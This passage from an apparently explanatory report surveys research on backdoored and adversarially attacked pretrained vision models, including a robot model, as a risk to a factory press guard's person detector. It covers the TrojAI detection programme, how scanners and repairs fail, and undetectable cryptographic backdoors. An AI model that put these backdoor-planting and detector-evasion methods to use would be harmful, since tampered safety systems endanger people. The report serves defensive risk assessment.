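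The attack depends on the user leaving most of the network frozen. In these tests the user froze between three quarters and fifteen sixteenths of the layers. That was plausible in 2019, when Google's and Facebook's tutorials suggested training only the last layer. Of the four defences the researchers tried, only training several layers disrupted the backdoor, and it could reduce accuracy somewhat. Jin and colleagues report that the attack's success rate falls from 99 per cent to zero if the user trains every layer.

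The press guard is close to that second case, since only two of its backbone's layers are frozen. Yao and colleagues found that their attack was much less effective when they planted the trigger in early layers, although they thought an attacker with more data and computing power might make it work.

Jia, Liu and Gong's *BadEncoder* (2021) extends the idea to encoders trained without hand-made labels. One tampered encoder passed its backdoor to classifiers for several tasks at once, with high attack success and no loss of ordinary accuracy. The demonstrations included Google's ImageNet encoder and OpenAI's CLIP, and the defences tested were insufficient. An attacker who controls the weights can target the features that any new classifier will use, which avoids the weakness Carlini and Terzis noticed in backdoors planted through CLIP's training data.

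### Backdoors that appear after fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues designed a backdoor attack that works after full fine-tuning, which by 2025 was thought to erase most planted behaviour. The attacker publishes what looks like a normal general-purpose backbone, and tests on it find no backdoor, with or without the trigger. After the user trains every layer on clean images, the trigger starts to work.

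The attacker guesses the user's task and collects some similar images. They imitate the user's fine-tuning on several copies of the backbone and look for a trigger that works across the copies. They teach the backbone the real task and the response to the trigger together, then train it to suppress that response before release, which hides the response without removing what produces it. Jin and colleagues do not claim to know why clean fine-tuning brings the response back. Their mathematics only gives conditions under which a backdoor carries over from the imitation to the real user's model.

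The experiments covered four backbones: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, CLIP and DINOv2, a newer one trained on unlabelled images. The ResNet-50 weights came from the same PyTorch vision package that supplies the guard's detector. The table gives the ResNet-50 results against three earlier attacks. In the first two columns, the attacker and the user had different pictures from the same collection of aerial photographs, which has 45 classes, and the attacker's target label was "parking lot". In the third, the user had a different aerial collection. In the last, the user trained on tissue images from three hospitals and tested on images from a fourth, and the attacker's target label was "no tumour".

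| Attack | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning | Flip rate, second aerial collection | Flip rate, fourth hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison-then-Hide | 0.01% | 87.1% | 87.5% | 71.8% |
| FAB | 97.3% | 22.4% | 17.9% | 58.3% |
| Hibernated Backdoor | 7.0% | 12.3% | 12.3% | 63.3% |
| Latent Backdoor (Yao and colleagues) | 1.3% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 1.9% |

After fine-tuning, the tampered network still classified 92.9 per cent of ordinary aerial scenes correctly.

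The attack's advantage over older attacks varies. On the fourth hospital, the margins of error overlap. When ResNet-18 was fine-tuned to read house numbers, the attack reached 54.1 per cent, against 53.8 per cent for Hibernated Backdoor and 52.3 per cent for FAB. The newer backbones, CLIP and DINOv2, were harder to tamper with. On the second aerial collection, the flip rate was 48.9 per cent for CLIP, give or take 17 points, and 39.7 per cent for DINOv2.

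Whether the backdoor survived depended partly on how well the network could already do the user's task when the attacker planted it. FAB's network correctly labelled only 2.8 per cent of the aerial scenes, so the user's training had to reorganise its features and removed most of the backdoor in the process. A network that already does the task well has less to relearn. In the researchers' own attack, versions that had learned the task better kept more of the backdoor. Good performance on the task was not enough, though, since Hibernated Backdoor's network labelled 68 per cent of the scenes correctly and its backdoor still mostly failed. The trigger's design also mattered, and fine-tuning largely erased the effect of simpler patterns such as random noise.

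An attack's success rate on single pictures does not translate directly into danger at the press, because the guard checks several pictures a second. If each picture were an independent trial, an attack that works 87 per cent of the time would hide someone for ten pictures in a row about one time in four, and one that works 40 per cent of the time would do so about once in 10,000. Consecutive pictures of the same person look much alike, so the real chance probably lies between these figures and the single-picture rates.

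### Attempts to remove the backdoor

Jin and colleagues tried seven published defences. One detector missed every tampered model, and another flagged only one of the five fine-tuned networks and identified the wrong class. Attempts at repair helped temporarily. Pruning, which removes neurons that ordinary images rarely activate, cut attack success in the finished model from 87 to 20 per cent but also cut accuracy from 93 to 62 per cent. When the researchers fine-tuned again to recover the accuracy, attack success rose to 48 per cent. Pruning the backbone before the user's training left attack success at 60 per cent.

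Another method, MIMIC, retrains the suspect network to imitate a clean reference. This cut attack success to below 4 per cent, but further fine-tuning raised it, in one case to 47 per cent. MIMIC worked best when the reference was a truly clean copy of the encoder, but a builder who had such a copy could use it instead of the suspect network. MARTINI, which tries to reconstruct the trigger and train the model against it, left attack success at 81.5 per cent after fine-tuning. A filter called DeDe looked effective only because it rejected between 79 and 89 per cent of ordinary images, a rate that would make it unusable on a machine guard.

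CLIP-Inspector was the exception, flagging all five tampered CLIP models. Its repair reduced attack success to 2.2 per cent while accuracy stayed at 95.1 per cent. It works only on CLIP, so it would not help with the guard's ResNet-50.

### Backbones that the user never changes

Some users do not fine-tune the backbone. In visual prompt learning, the user keeps its weights fixed and trains a border of pixels that the software adds to every picture. The border changes the picture so that the network's existing outputs can be used for a new set of labels. This saves computing power, but it also leaves any tampering in the weights intact.

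In *BADBONE*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tampered with two ResNets from PyTorch's vision package and with BiT, a ResNet-50 that its developers had trained on a larger set of ImageNet images. They then trained borders for three tasks: everyday objects, house numbers and land use in satellite images. The trigger was a white square 10 pixels wide in the corner of a 224-pixel-wide picture. For ResNet-50, the attack success rate was between 96.9 and 99.2 per cent, while the same square on an untampered backbone produced the attacker's label between 10.7 and 23.0 per cent of the time. The square had no effect without a trained border. When it was added to ImageNet pictures, the tampered ResNet-50 behaved just as the untampered one did.

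The tampered ResNet-50 would have looked like an improvement to a user classifying everyday objects. With a border, it reached 91.0 per cent accuracy on them, against 51.6 per cent for the clean backbone, because the attacker had trained it on similar pictures. But its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.2 to 72.0 per cent, which anyone could discover by rerunning the standard test and comparing the result with the original's published score. That comparison is not possible if the attacker releases the file as a new model with its own score.

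Yang and colleagues tried six defences and judged them largely ineffective. One detector, MNTD, identified the tampered BiT models but mostly missed the ResNets. After repair with NAD, which includes fine-tuning on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, the attack on ResNet-50 still had a 99.1 per cent success rate. Their verdict on another method, CLP, seems too harsh. CLP removed the backdoor from ResNet-18, but they count it as a failure because accuracy on everyday objects fell from 77.5 to 52.1 per cent. A clean ResNet-18 scores 54.1 per cent on the same task, so the user lost roughly the accuracy that the attacker had added.

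### A robot and a blue mug

Vision-language-action models take camera pictures and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They are harder to attack because a robot's task involves a long series of decisions and the robot can correct itself along the way. Developers publish general versions, and users fine-tune them for their own robots.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, measured how much each part of a model that turns images and language into movement changes during fine-tuning. The parts that process the images and language changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce the movement. They planted their backdoor only in the parts that barely changed. An ordinary object in the scene, such as a blue mug, triggered it.

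They measure success by how much of its normal ability the robot loses when the trigger is in view, reduced if the tampering also harms ordinary work:

Attack success = (1 − tampered robot's success with trigger ÷ normal robot's success with trigger) × (tampered robot's success without trigger ÷ normal robot's success without trigger)

In simulation, the backdoor's success rate after the user's clean fine-tuning averaged 95.3 per cent for OpenVLA-7B, 85.9 per cent for π0.5 and 91.7 per cent for SpatialVLA-4B. BadVLA, an earlier attack on such models, reached 31.7, 45.2 and 39.4 per cent respectively. Most of the difference came from where the backdoor was placed. For OpenVLA-7B, the success rate was 42.2 per cent when the backdoor was spread through the whole model and 10.8 per cent when it was placed in the parts that change most during fine-tuning.

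The researchers then ran a tampered OpenVLA model on a real arm, a Franka Research 3, with everyday objects on a table.

| Task | Normal robot, trigger in view | Tampered robot, no trigger | Tampered robot, trigger in view | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knock an object over | 45% | 44% | 8% | 78.6% |
| Cover an object with a towel | 24% | 23% | 6% | 71.9% |
| Put an object in a box | 18% | 18% | 2% | 88.9% |

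For the first task, the calculation is (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), where 46 per cent is the normal robot's success rate without the trigger. The average across the three tasks is 79.8 per cent. The normal robot failed most attempts at these tasks anyway, and the trigger lowered average success from 29 per cent to about 5, so the score doesn't mean that an attacker can control the robot four times out of five. The measure also counts every failure alike, whether the arm stopped short or hit something, so it can't show whether anyone nearby would have been in danger.

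Heavily compressing the camera images, adding noise to them, or resetting a fifth of the model's modules still left the attack's success rate in simulation at 87 per cent or more.

The finding about which parts change is more relevant to the guard than the robot itself. The builder's short training run probably changes the backbone's weights very little, and the frozen layers don't change at all. Nobody measured this for a Faster R-CNN detector in these experiments, but it's a reason not to assume that a short fine-tuning run removes a backdoor.

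### Where the effect weakens

A backdoor survives best when the attacker has guessed the user's task. Jin and colleagues prepared a backbone for house numbers. The flip rate was 45.2 per cent when the user also worked on house numbers, and 0.04 per cent when the user fine-tuned on handwritten digits, which have the same ten labels but look quite different. Yang and colleagues prepared a backbone for sorting faces by gender and then used it for everyday objects. The trigger still worked 79.3 per cent of the time, but accuracy was 11.5 per cent, close to random guessing among ten classes and too low for anyone to install the model.

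A builder with an unusual task, such as inspecting weld cracks through a particular kind of lens, therefore has some natural protection. The press guard has little, because an attacker can easily guess that its task is to detect people on a factory floor and collect pictures of people.

The evidence on whether longer fine-tuning removes a backdoor is indirect. When Jin and colleagues gave the user some 600,000 images and the attacker 3,000, the attack still succeeded 55.3 per cent of the time. Attack success fell when the user's training set included the same pictures that the attacker had tampered with, correctly labelled. It was 99.7 per cent with no overlap, 7.2 per cent with three quarters of the pictures and zero with all of them, but results with a quarter or a half varied widely between runs. A builder who uses only their own photographs does not get this benefit.

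Training from random starting weights uses nothing from the attacker's file. For the guard, that would mean repeating the ImageNet and COCO training on data-centre processors, and the builder would then rely only on the public images.

Most of these triggers exist only as pixels. Yang and colleagues' trigger is a white square in a fixed corner of the image, and Jin and colleagues' is a faint pattern over the whole image that changes each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. Someone walking past a camera cannot produce either, but software that handles the images before they reach the model could. Camera noise also interferes with triggers. When Jin and colleagues added moderate noise to the aerial images, accuracy fell from 89.5 to 84.2 per cent and attack success from 93.9 to 78.2 per cent. Under heavy noise, the model was right only half the time and the trigger hardly worked.

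Fewer experiments have tested physical triggers. One used a Post-it note on a single stop sign, and another used objects on the robot's table. Yao and colleagues also report attacks with physical data on road signs, the irises of laboratory volunteers and the faces of politicians. None of these tested a person detector viewing a factory floor from above, where a sticker on a hard hat would appear at many sizes and angles and sometimes in shadow. Gu and colleagues scaled their stickers to the size of each sign but couldn't match the angle, and the trigger still worked on most signs. This evidence makes it plausible that a sticker could hide its wearer from a fine-tuned detector, but this remains untested.

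### Outside the laboratory

In all six papers, the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. None reports a backdoor found in a deployed vision system, so whether any exist in the field remains an open question. The lack of reports is weak reassurance, because a dormant backdoor produces no symptoms. If the guard missed a person, investigators would probably suspect the lighting, the lens or the relay long before the weights, and by then the person might have left with the sticker that triggered the failure.

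Such an attack is less likely because the attacker has to get the builder to choose a particular file, guess the task well, and then bring the right object in front of the right camera. The attack takes little computing, though. Jin and colleagues' complete runs took between half an hour and six hours on a single professional graphics card. Distributing the model is harder, but in 2017 Gu and colleagues found that people often obtained pretrained models in ways that would have let an attacker substitute a tampered one.

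The builder can reduce the risk of downloading backdoored weights by getting them from the original developers and checking the full hash. It is also sensible to distrust an unfamiliar backbone that does surprisingly well on the builder's own task before any fine-tuning. An honest publisher may have trained it for similar work, but an attacker targeting a particular kind of industrial plant may have done the same.

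## The TrojAI programme: can a tampered model be recognised?

A builder who can't trace a backbone to its original developers might hope to test the file itself for tampering. The US government spent several years trying to develop such a test through TrojAI, a programme of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the country's intelligence agencies. "Trojan" is the programme's term for a backdoor. The history and results in this section come from the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

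IARPA announced the programme in February 2019, and research began in 2020. IARPA wanted software that could "quickly, accurately, and robustly detect Trojans in AIs before they are deployed". Competing teams from universities and companies had to judge whether a finished model contained a Trojan without seeing its training data, because most buyers cannot see that data either. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to removing backdoors as well as finding them.

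### Nineteen thousand test models

NIST and its partners built the test models in rounds, each devoted to one task. In total they trained 19,264 networks and planted backdoors in about half. They published some of each round's models for teams to develop detectors on and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its detector as a software package, and NIST ran it on the secret models using machines with no internet connection. In many rounds NIST also held back a further set of models to check whether teams were tuning their detectors to the secret ones through repeated submissions.

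The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 published models and 200 secret ones. These models classified traffic signs pasted onto street photographs, and a typical trigger was a coloured polygon on the sign. Later triggers worked only in one position or one colour, or tinted the whole picture like an Instagram filter. Object detectors followed in 2022 and 2023. In one example, a patch on a zebra makes the detector miss that zebra while it still finds the others in the herd. The builder of the press guard fears that its detector could miss a worker in the same way.

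Alongside the vision rounds, the programme added language models in 2021, malware detectors in 2022 and agents trained by trial and error in 2023. By 2024 it included language models with up to 9 billion weights. Rounds contained fewer models as the models grew larger, and one language-model round in April 2024 had only 24. NIST also published fewer example models, sometimes only one clean and one tampered, because a real buyer would have few.

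A poorly trained network also makes strange mistakes, so a detector may flag it as tampered. The test team therefore kept only networks that met a standard of accuracy and tried to make them resistant to adversarial examples. False alarms were still a major problem. Public hubs apply no such standard, so a detector would probably raise more false alarms there than in the programme.

### Reading the weights

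Weight analysis searches a network's weights for traces of tampering, without running the network on any images. A team first collects many clean and tampered networks of the same kind. For each network, it computes features such as the smallest, largest and average weight in every layer. It then trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart and applies it to the features of the model under test.

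The method can work because an attacker has to change weights to make the network respond to a trigger. One team examined only a classifier's last layer, which has a row of weights for each class. If a trigger sends every kind of image to one class, that class has to cover a much wider range of features than the others, and its row contains unusually large positive weights. A simple outlier test can find such a row. A builder would have to run this test before replacing the last layer, and it would presumably miss the attack by Yao and colleagues, where the published network has no row for the target.

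Another team used the weights directly, in a method that *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) also describes. Many test networks had started from the same public model, so the team subtracted that model's weights and kept the differences. It ranked individual weights by how well each one alone separated clean networks from tampered ones, and kept the best 1,000. The final score is a weighted sum turned into a probability:

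Probability of tampering = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀ + b))

The x values are the 1,000 numbers selected from the model under test, and the classifier learns the w values and b from the examples.

Subtraction helps only if the reference model is clean. If someone had tampered with the COCO detector before the metalworks downloaded it, subtracting that same file from the finished guard would remove much of the evidence.

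Networks trained from scratch are harder to compare. The neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the network does, so the 500th weight in one network need not correspond to the 500th in another. The team therefore sorted the weights in each layer by size, which makes the layers comparable but discards the weights' positions. On small networks for reading handwritten digits, sorting raised the detector's score from 0.54 to 0.87 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). For ResNets fine-tuned from a public model, it lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.80.

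### Searching for the trigger

The other family of detectors runs the network and tries to reconstruct the trigger, which researchers call trigger inversion. The search starts with a few clean images, a class that the attacker might have targeted, and an arbitrary patch. A mask of numbers between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the patch covers each pixel:

Altered image = (1 − mask) × original image + mask × pattern

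The software measures how far the network's answers on the altered images are from the target class. It then works backwards through the network to find which small changes to the mask and pattern would bring the answers closer, makes those changes and repeats. A penalty for large masks favours a small patch. The software does this for each possible target class. For most classes, it takes a large patch to make the network assign other images to that class, so a class that needs only a tiny one is suspicious.

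Searching every class takes a long time. K-Arm, a method from Purdue University and its partners, cut scanning time by 62 to 99 per cent compared with two earlier methods by working on one class at a time and favouring classes whose patches are small or shrinking fast. In one tampered model, the true target's patch was larger than many others until the fifth round of searching, so a method that relied only on early patch size could have discarded it.

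Object detectors are much harder to search, because each picture contains many candidate boxes and the trigger may affect any of them. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per detector, while the programme allowed 10 minutes. Purdue's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by starting with the most suspicious pairs of classes and dropping boxes that responded weakly. Reese and colleagues report that it averaged 0.94 accuracy on 594 detectors, compared with 0.61 for scanners adapted from image classification.

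A patch that fools a network does not prove that someone planted a backdoor, because some patches also fool untampered networks. ODSCAN found patches that worked more than half the time in untampered object detectors. Ex-Ray, another tool from the programme, tries to filter out such natural patches. It classifies a patch as natural if the patch changes the same features that normally distinguish the object's true class from the class the network wrongly assigns.

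### Scores in the vision rounds

The programme eventually used the area under the curve (AUC) as its main score. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen tampered model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. In the four image-classification rounds from June 2020 to February 2021, each with about 1,000 published models, the best trigger-search detectors scored between 0.91 and 0.93. The table gives the best figures that Reese and colleagues list for each family in the three later detection rounds for vision.

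| Round | Published models | Architectures | Trigger search | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 144 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 288 | 3 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 3 | 0.93 | 0.75 |

Weight analysis did very well when the models under test closely resembled the published ones. The August 2022 round used two architectures and a single dataset, which suited detectors trained on examples. The February 2023 round mixed several datasets and architectures, and the linear method that had scored 0.96 and 0.99 fell to between 0.51 and 0.56, hardly better than guessing. Trigger search held up better because it examines the behaviour of the network being tested. The last round is the most relevant of the three because the press guard is an object detector that a builder has trained on private photographs.

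The test team also ran detectors from the August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 rounds on models from the other two rounds. All the models were image classifiers, but detectors that did well in their own round often did poorly on the others. None of the December 2020 detectors worked well on the February 2021 models. One group's February 2021 detectors did work well on the August 2020 models, but by then the group had seen that round's published examples. A buyer needs a detector that works on models the detector's developers have never seen, and the results on such models were poor.

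Weight analysis became less accurate as networks grew, with the dataset and trigger held constant, probably because a larger network can spread the changes made by tampering over more weights. These changes may also be easier to detect in ResNets than in older designs such as VGG. Adapting a detector from images to language took substantial work even when the basic idea stayed the same.

Nobody in these rounds tried to defeat the detectors after seeing how they worked. One of the programme's own teams showed what such an attacker could do with a method called GRASP. It changes how the network's outputs vary around the trigger, so that a search guided by those variations fails to find the trigger, even though the trigger still works.

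### Removing a backdoor

The programme measured removal with a score called fidelity:

Fidelity = (attack success before − attack success after) ÷ attack success before × (accuracy after ÷ accuracy before)

A perfect repair would score 1. Jin and colleagues tried pruning, which cut attack success from 87 to 20 per cent but also cut accuracy from 93 to 62 per cent. That gives a score of 67/87 × 62/93, or about 0.51.

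In TrojAI's June 2024 round for image classifiers, pruning scored almost the same, 0.52. After pruning, triggers still worked 24 per cent of the time, and models that had never contained a backdoor were only 51 per cent accurate. An owner who treats a model on suspicion alone may therefore ruin a good one.

A method from the research institute SRI did far better. A second network compares the activity inside the suspect one with its activity on 300 reference pictures, and corrects any that looks wrong. Triggers then worked 7 per cent of the time, accuracy stayed at 96 per cent or more, and fidelity was 0.94 or 0.97 (the report gives both). But SRI had trained the second network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them tampered, so the result is weak evidence that the method would work on a tampered person detector. In a related experiment, using reference pictures from a different setting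 raised the remaining attack success rate from 18 to 29 per cent. The backdoor also stays in the weights, and a plant would have to install and maintain the second network beside the first.

Some methods change the weights instead. SEAM trains the network on random labels until it forgets both its real task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the real task with a small set of correct examples. Results were weaker for language models than for images. In a late-2024 ranking of entries for removing backdoors from language models, the best fidelity was 0.52, and NIST's own example entry scored 0.45.

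Reese and colleagues conclude that the problem of removing a backdoor completely without harming the model is still unsolved, and that an owner can't be sure a repaired model is clean. For the guard, replacing a suspect backbone with one from a better source would usually be cheaper and more convincing than repairing it.

### When tampering is rare

About half of the programme's models were tampered, but the share on public hubs is unknown and probably far smaller. This changes what a detector's verdict means. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that one backbone in every 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner flags 90 per cent of tampered models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones. Those rates roughly match an AUC of 0.96 if the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width. Among 10,000 backbones, the scanner would give these results:

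| | Tampered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 999 | 1,008 |
| Passed | 1 | 8,991 | 8,992 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged model is really tampered is 9 out of 1,008, or 0.9 per cent. In general, for a share of tampered models b:

Chance that a flagged model is tampered = (true positive rate × b) ÷ (true positive rate × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

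The chance that a passed model is clean is 8,991 out of 8,992, or 99.99 per cent, but 99.9 per cent of the models were clean before the scan. The scan has reduced the risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000. If half the models were tampered, as in TrojAI, 90 per cent of the models the same scanner flagged would be tampered and 90 per cent of those it passed would be clean.

If the scanner wrongly flagged only one clean model in 1,000, about 47 per cent of its flags would be correct, but TrojAI's test sets were too small to demonstrate such a rate. The main test set in the February 2023 round had 185 models. If half were clean and a detector flagged none of them, the test would establish only that its false positive rate was probably below 3.3 per cent, by the rule of thumb used for the guard's 3,000 trials. A second scanner could recheck the flagged models. If it had the same rates as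 the first and its errors were independent, the share of correct flags would rise from 0.9 to 7.5 per cent. But independence is doubtful, because two trigger searches may well be misled by the same natural weakness in a model.

False alarms do little harm when a builder is choosing among many public backbones, because the builder can drop a flagged one. They are much more serious if the plant has already installed the model and must plan an outage to replace it, or if the buyer wants to accuse the publisher.

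Missed backdoors matter more to someone relying on a pass. Suppose attackers have learned to avoid the scanner, so that it catches only 20 per cent of tampered models. Eight of the ten tampered models would then pass, and the chance that a passed model had been tampered with would be about one in 1,100. The scan would have achieved almost nothing, but its report would look the same.

### Backdoors that no scanner can find

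*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) uses tools from cryptography to prove that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no practical test will find. It gives two constructions, for testers with different levels of access to the model.

One construction works on any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The trainer adds a signature check to the model. If one part of the input contains a valid signature for the rest, the model gives the attacker's answer. Otherwise it behaves normally. The attacker can sign any input by changing it slightly. A tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers would have to forge a signature to notice anything. Someone who can read the model's code might find the check, but not the key.

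The other construction defeats a tester who has the architecture, the weights and the training data. It applies to certain networks that compute random features from the input and train only the part of the network that follows. The attacker uses the prescribed training method and data, and only hides a pattern in the random numbers. Without the attacker's secret, distinguishing these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible.

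Both proofs rely on standard cryptographic assumptions and assume that the tester has realistic computing power. The construction for full access rules out a scanner guaranteed to find every backdoor in every kind of model. It does not cover a ResNet-50 whose layers have all been trained, so it doesn't show that a backdoor in the guard's detector would be undetectable.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of its training examples cannot plant a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. If training can teach a network the rule that decides what counts as a trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn it by running the same training. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the secret behind the rule was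 a single position in the text, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together, but when it was designed to be cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

This result is little help to the builder of a press guard. It requires examples labelled as triggering or not triggering the backdoor, and the builder has none before an accident. It also does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly or control the randomness in training, and the publisher of a weights file can do both.

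It may still be possible to disable a backdoor that can't be detected, because a treatment can be applied to every model without deciding which ones were tampered with, as long as it does little harm to the clean ones. Reese and colleagues cite the 2022 work as evidence that this approach may be practical. One candidate is randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to guard against small planted changes and can come with a mathematical guarantee. In a common version, the software runs the network on many noisy copies of a picture and takes the majority answer, so a faint trigger is lost in the noise. But a sticker on a hard hat is not faint, and running the network 100 times on each picture would be too slow for a small computer that has to stop a press within a fraction of a second.

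### What a clean scan is worth

A clean result applies only to the file that was scanned. Fine-tuning or rounding the weights can bring out a backdoor that did not show in the download, so the builder should also scan the finished guard and record each scanned file's hash with its result. Weight analysis is hard to apply to the finished guard, because training the classifier would require dozens of similar guards, some deliberately tampered with. Trigger search suits it better, because the guard has only two classes, person and background, and the builder already has suitable photographs.

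A supplier offering a scan certificate should be able to say what share of tampered models its scanner missed, at the threshold it uses, in tests on detectors of the same design as the one supplied. It should also name the kinds of trigger in the test. An AUC alone doesn't provide this information, and without it a buyer can't calculate how far the scan has reduced the risk.

Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations set up a dedicated team or certification body to test models before critical use, and combine this with checks on where data and models came from, filters on incoming data and monitoring in service. A practical advantage of trigger search is that the builder can test a suspicious patch by printing it, sticking it on a hard hat and walking under the camera with the press disconnected. If the search finds nothing, the builder can record that it found no small patch that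 hides a person from this version of the guard. The model could still have a backdoor triggered by something else, such as an ordinary object, a tint over the whole picture or a pattern designed to escape the search.

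## What an attacker gains from knowing the public model

A search for triggers can find a patch that hides a person even when nobody has tampered with the model. Suppose the press guard's ResNet-50 backbone, its COCO detector and every file that reached the metalworks are exactly as their makers intended. An attacker can still download the same detector, study it for months, and come to the press with a patch that already works on a model closely related to the guard's.

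### Copying the features of another picture

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, studied attacks on image classifiers fine-tuned from a public model. Their attacker knows which public model the owner used, has its weights, and knows which layers the owner froze. The attacker cannot see the fine-tuned model or the owner's training pictures, and can submit very few pictures to the fine-tuned model, perhaps only one.

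The attack works because each layer of a network receives only the output of the layer before it. If two pictures produce identical features at the last frozen layer, all the later layers treat them alike, however the owner trained those layers. The attacker therefore uses the public model to make changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice but bring its features close to those of a different picture. The researchers tried this on four tasks.

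| Task | Public base model | Frozen layers | Attacker's chosen wrong answer | Any wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | VGG-Face | 15 of 16 | 92.6% | 100% |
| Irises | VGG16 | 15 of 16 | 95.9% | 100% |
| Traffic signs | VGG16 | 10 of 16 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | ResNet-50 | none | 1.1% | 37.25% |

The attack succeeded less often as the owner retrained more of the network. The iris model was so sensitive to noise that almost any alteration confused it, which inflates its last figure. An ordinary adversarial attack aimed at the base model's own labels fooled the fine-tuned models with fewer than 0.3 per cent of its pictures, because the weakness they shared with the base model was in the features.

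Full fine-tuning is not always as good a defence as the flower result suggests. In another test in the same paper, Wang and colleagues followed PyTorch's tutorial for telling ants from bees and fine-tuned every layer. The attack still produced the attacker's chosen answer 87.4 per cent of the time, compared with 88.0 per cent when only the last layer was trained. They attribute this to the short training (25 passes at a low learning rate), which hardly changed the weights. Fine-tuning probably protects a model only to the extent that it changes the weights, and the press guard's weights probably change very little.

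Owners with few pictures also have less choice about how many layers to retrain. With 50 training pictures per person instead of 90, the face model was only 19.1 per cent accurate when two more layers were also trained, compared with 97.69 per cent when those layers were frozen.

### Recognising the base model

An attacker who does not know the base model may be able to identify it. Wang and colleagues made test images that cancel out the features of one particular base model. If the owner used that base model and trained only the last layer, the output for such an image depends only on that layer's constants, and the scores for the different classes are nearly equal. On a scale from 0 (all scores equal) to 1, models built on the matching base model were below 0.058 and the others above 0.443.

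The method identified the right base model among seven candidates using ten pictures per candidate. It could also distinguish between two versions of Google's InceptionV3 with the same architecture but different weights. It failed on the traffic-sign and flower models, whose owners had retrained more layers. It also requires the model's scores, and the press guard reveals only whether the press stops.

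An attacker who can read a model's internal features can compare them with those of public models. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026) reports that a measure of feature similarity distinguished pairs of encoders in the same family from unrelated pairs with an AUC of 0.92. The measure identifies a model's family but not its exact parent. It could also help a builder detect alterations, because the similarity between a clean encoder and an altered copy fell steadily as the alteration grew stronger.

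### From classifiers to CLIP and DINO

Later attacks required less knowledge of the target. Rezaei and Liu argued in *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (2019) that the pretrained model alone is enough to mount an attack. *Headless Horseman* (2020) used only a network's feature extractor, with no information about the victim's classes, and cut a small ResNet's accuracy by over 40 per cent. The survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019) concluded that the most effective protection was to change the feature extractor so that it no longer resembled the public one.

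Attacks on features matter more now that one encoder serves many tasks. *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues, 2025) studied 18 public encoders with between 21 million and 1.1 billion weights, including DINOv2. The attack altered pictures to push the encoder's features as far as possible from their normal values, whatever the task, while changing each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255. It disrupted several tasks at once, such as classifying a picture and outlining the objects in it. Attacks designed for a single task did the most damage to that task but carried over poorly to others. Ordinary damage, such as JPEG compression or blurring, had little effect on the same systems, so tolerating such damage is little evidence that a system can resist an attacker. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva,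 Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports similar disruption for CLIP, including in captioning and depth estimation.

How much fine-tuning protects a model is still disputed. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that an attack built from the public backbone alone was nearly as effective as one with full access to the fine-tuned model, regardless of how the owner had tuned it, and outperformed a strong attack that could query the finished model many times. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' results on ants and bees but conflicts with their results on flowers. However, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 finding by Katzir and Elovici that nobody can reliably predict whether a given adversarial example will fool a model the attacker has not seen.

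The most recent figures show that an attack's success can depend heavily on having the exact encoder the system uses. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) describes pictures that look almost empty to a person but an encoder matches to a chosen target. They are relevant to systems that search or filter pictures with an unmodified public encoder. The table shows how often the near-blank picture retrieved its target as the first result.

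| Encoder used to make the picture | Encoder under attack | Success |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | the same | 93.9% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/32 | 1.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | 0.6% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | the same | 85.5% |
| DINOv3 ViT-B/16 | CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.2% |

Even another CLIP model was almost immune. But if a system uses a fixed encoder that anyone can download, its situation matches the rows of the table that favour the attacker. Industrial users are considering such encoders. *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection* (2026), for example, compares DINOv3 with ImageNet pretraining on photographs and X-rays.

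### Triggers that nobody planted

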